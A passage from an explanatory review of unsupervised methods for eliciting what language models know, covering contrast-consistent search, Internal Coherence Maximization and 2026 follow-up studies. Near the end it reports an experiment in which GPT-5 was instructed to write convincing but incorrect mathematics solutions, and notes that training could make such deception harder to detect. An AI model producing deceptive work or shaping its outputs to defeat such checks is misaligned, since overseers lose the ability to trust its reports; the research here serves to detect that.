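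Dragonevskiy also tried correcting the untrained model's answers, using 206 pairs of statements. The share of correct answers rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on statements paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases.

The loss doesn't contradict the guarantee, which concerns squared error, not the number of correct answers. Suppose a model gives a true statement a probability of 0.55 under one wording and 0.35 under another. If we count a probability above 0.5 as "true", one answer is right. The correction changes both probabilities to 0.45, which makes both answers wrong, but the total squared error falls from 0.45² + 0.65² = 0.625 to 2 × 0.55² = 0.605. The loss on paraphrases was also small, a net of at most 13 answers, and could be due to chance.

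The correction may have helped with negations because it removes a tendency to say yes. Suppose a model gives a true statement a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.7, so that it gets only the first right. The correction changes these to 0.55 and 0.45, which makes both answers right, because the model had already ranked the true statement higher. Averaging two paraphrases can't remove the tendency, because the tendency raises the probabilities of both.

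### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues used coherence to look for knowledge inside a model without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from pairs of texts such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A program records the model's activations for each text and subtracts the average for all the texts that end in the same word, so that the words "yes" and "no" themselves matter less. It then trains a probe to turn the activations into probabilities p⁺ for the "yes" text and p⁻ for the "no" text. The probe learns by minimizing

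[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes probabilities near 0.5, since a probe that always answered 0.5 would otherwise have zero loss. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few things a model represents, other than its knowledge, would behave this way.

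Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the formula perfectly. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, even though the probe only detects whether the number of letters is even. They also proved that, with a slightly corrected formula, one can change any probe's answers to any other set of answers without changing its loss.

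The proofs don't show that a real probe would learn such a feature. A simple probe may be unable to compute it from the activations, and training may favor a different feature. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the method on movie reviews, using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to 50%, and many of them identified the added word perfectly.

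In a more realistic test, each prompt said whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. They may have done this by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than by representing her opinion as such. In another test, the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would give for new texts about companies, although they classified other texts well.

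Burns suggested that a model would have only a few features that behave like truth, so people could examine each one and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because predicting internet text requires representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of those sets of beliefs could be about as coherent as the model's own.

The consistency requirement may not have contributed much even where the method worked. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique that doesn't impose this requirement, made similar predictions and was about 97% as effective in the original experiments.

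### Internal Coherence Maximization

A later method uses what the model has learned about the meaning of the questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. It looks for labels that the model can predict from each other. If yᵢ is the label for example xᵢ, the score of a set of labels is

α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions,

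where P is the model's own probability and α sets the balance between the two parts. Without the second part, labeling everything "true" could score well, because each label would be easy to predict from the rest. The rules about contradictions are simple. For example, two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be true.

There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the program searches step by step:

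1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks an example and has the model label it after reading the others labeled so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the combinations that don't conflict and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the score has risen. If the score has fallen, it keeps the change only with some probability, which is lower for bigger drops and decreases as the search continues.

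Suppose the examples include "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", and the reverse of each claim. The rules about contradictions would allow the program to label the first two claims false and their reverses true. But the model has learned enough about harmlessness to assign that labeling a lower probability, and contrast-consistent search lacked this information.

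Wen and colleagues then trained models on the labels ICM had found. The table compares their accuracy with that of models trained on other labels and with the best probes from contrast-consistent search. The tasks were to judge solutions to grade-school math problems (GSM8K), judge answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and guess which of two blog posts a man had written.

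| Task | Benchmark or human labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Blog authors | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | – |

On the blog posts, people were right only about 60% of the time, so the method extracted information that human labels would not have supplied. Models trained on equally accurate labels with random errors did worse than those trained on the ICM labels, so the results weren't just due to the models' ability to ignore bad labels.

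Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another model rated this assistant's responses about as highly, on average, as those of an assistant trained with human labels. The ICM version scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

ICM fails when nothing leads the model to the intended concept. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. They asked the model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. Its labels could still have fitted together well, but under some other idea of a good poem. Similarly, if a model's idea of complexity differs from its users', making its complexity ratings more coherent could bring them closer to the wrong concept.

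### Follow-ups in 2026

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested which parts of ICM produced its results. On GSM8K and Alpaca, they had a model label examples one at a time, removed the contradictions, and trained the model on the remaining labels. It did almost as well as when trained on correct labels. On Alpaca, putting a single randomly labeled example in the prompt worked nearly as well as using several correctly labeled ones. Results on these benchmarks therefore show that a model can often do a task once it understands the task, but they are weak evidence that searching for mutually predictable labels finds the truth.

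The TruthfulQA result may be too high for another reason. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule for contradictions grouped answers by whether they had the same correct label. If several contradictory answers to a question were all false, the rule required the model to call them all true or all false, so one obviously false answer could lead it to label the rest false too. The rule gave the program some information from the answer key. But when Wen and colleagues removed the rule, the results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse, so that information probably doesn't explain most of the method's success.

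Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labeled all 256 examples. Someone without correct labels to check against wouldn't have known when to stop.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several related methods under harder conditions. It left out ICM because of the compute required, but included a less compute-intensive method in which a model repeatedly uses its own labels as examples. When each mathematics problem came with a note that someone agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation marks or changing the tense had much less effect. In another test, the task was to label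 political statements as factually correct or incorrect, but the labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

One of their tests bears directly on ratings of uncertainty. They mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgments, which have no agreed truth value. A good method should give the value judgments middling scores, but all the label-free methods gave them scores nearly as extreme as those for the mathematics.

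### Coherence as a training target

Training a model to be coherent can make its coherence weaker evidence that its judgments track real properties, much as holding a match under a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room. In an earlier example, a correlation had a probability of 0.9 if the model's judgments tracked the property and 0.1 if they followed surface cues, so finding it raised the probability of tracking from 0.5 to 0.9. If developers train a model to produce that correlation, the two probabilities might become 0.99 and 0.95, and finding it would raise the probability of tracking only from 0.5 to 0.51.

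In Dragonevskiy's first experiment, the collapsed and successful runs were trained on the same objective, and both were highly coherent on negations. Only questions with known answers showed which models still tracked the truth.

Training on some forms of coherence can improve others, so testing a form that the training left out does not necessarily provide an independent check. In the main experiment, the models never trained on bets involving chains such as "A is higher than B, B is higher than C, so A is higher than C", but the average profit from these bets still fell from 0.020 in the control to 0.0015. With Phi-3.5, profit also fell on a wording of negation that the model had not seen in training. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using arbitrage profit as a reward in training, which might make forecasts more useful. Telling whether the model had also become more accurate would then require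 outcomes or a very different kind of check.

Training for coherence could still make a model more accurate, even if its coherence is then poor evidence of this. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give the most developed argument that it should. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its total log probability under a model trained on a large amount of text,

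log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ | a₁) + log P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

A set of answers scores well if the model assigns each answer a high probability given the earlier ones. In one example, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and no other combination is as common. Mayonnaise for both is therefore the most coherent pair of answers, even though 35% of people have mustard on their burgers.

They answer the objection that a conspiracy theory can be coherent by pointing out that the model has already learned a great deal about the world. Most false theories conflict with something in its training text, so they score lower than the truth. On this view, the method does rely on supervision, which came from the people who wrote that text. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods of a certain kind, using the model that best approximates the source of the data gives the best guarantee of accuracy.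 They stress that the guarantee concerns the worst case and doesn't show that the method beats others in practice.

They also report an experiment in which coherence revealed deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems and, when told to, incorrect but convincing ones. A very small model rated the deceptive solutions higher when it judged them one at a time. But honest solutions to related problems raised each other's probability more than deceptive ones did. GPT-5 had not been trained to make its deceptive solutions fit together, however, and the researchers say it is unclear whether coherence would still reveal deception after such training.

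The reply is strongest for falsehoods that conflict with much of what a model has read. It is weaker for popular misconceptions and for errors that follow one simple rule, since the models trained on consistent errors did not favor the truth. The models with implanted beliefs are also evidence against Qiu and colleagues' claim that being plausible across many related contexts amounts to being truthful.

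Optimizing coherence can raise accuracy at first and then lower it if continued too long. Qiu and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 mathematics problems in light of each other. In the best condition, average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% after 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 46%, and that round came about halfway through, although picking the best of many noisy rounds exaggerates the peak. An early version of the procedure sometimes collapsed into a narrow set of answers, so the team had the model draw partly on its original context in every round. They recommend stopping once accuracy starts to fall, but detecting the fall requires checking at least some of the answers against a key.
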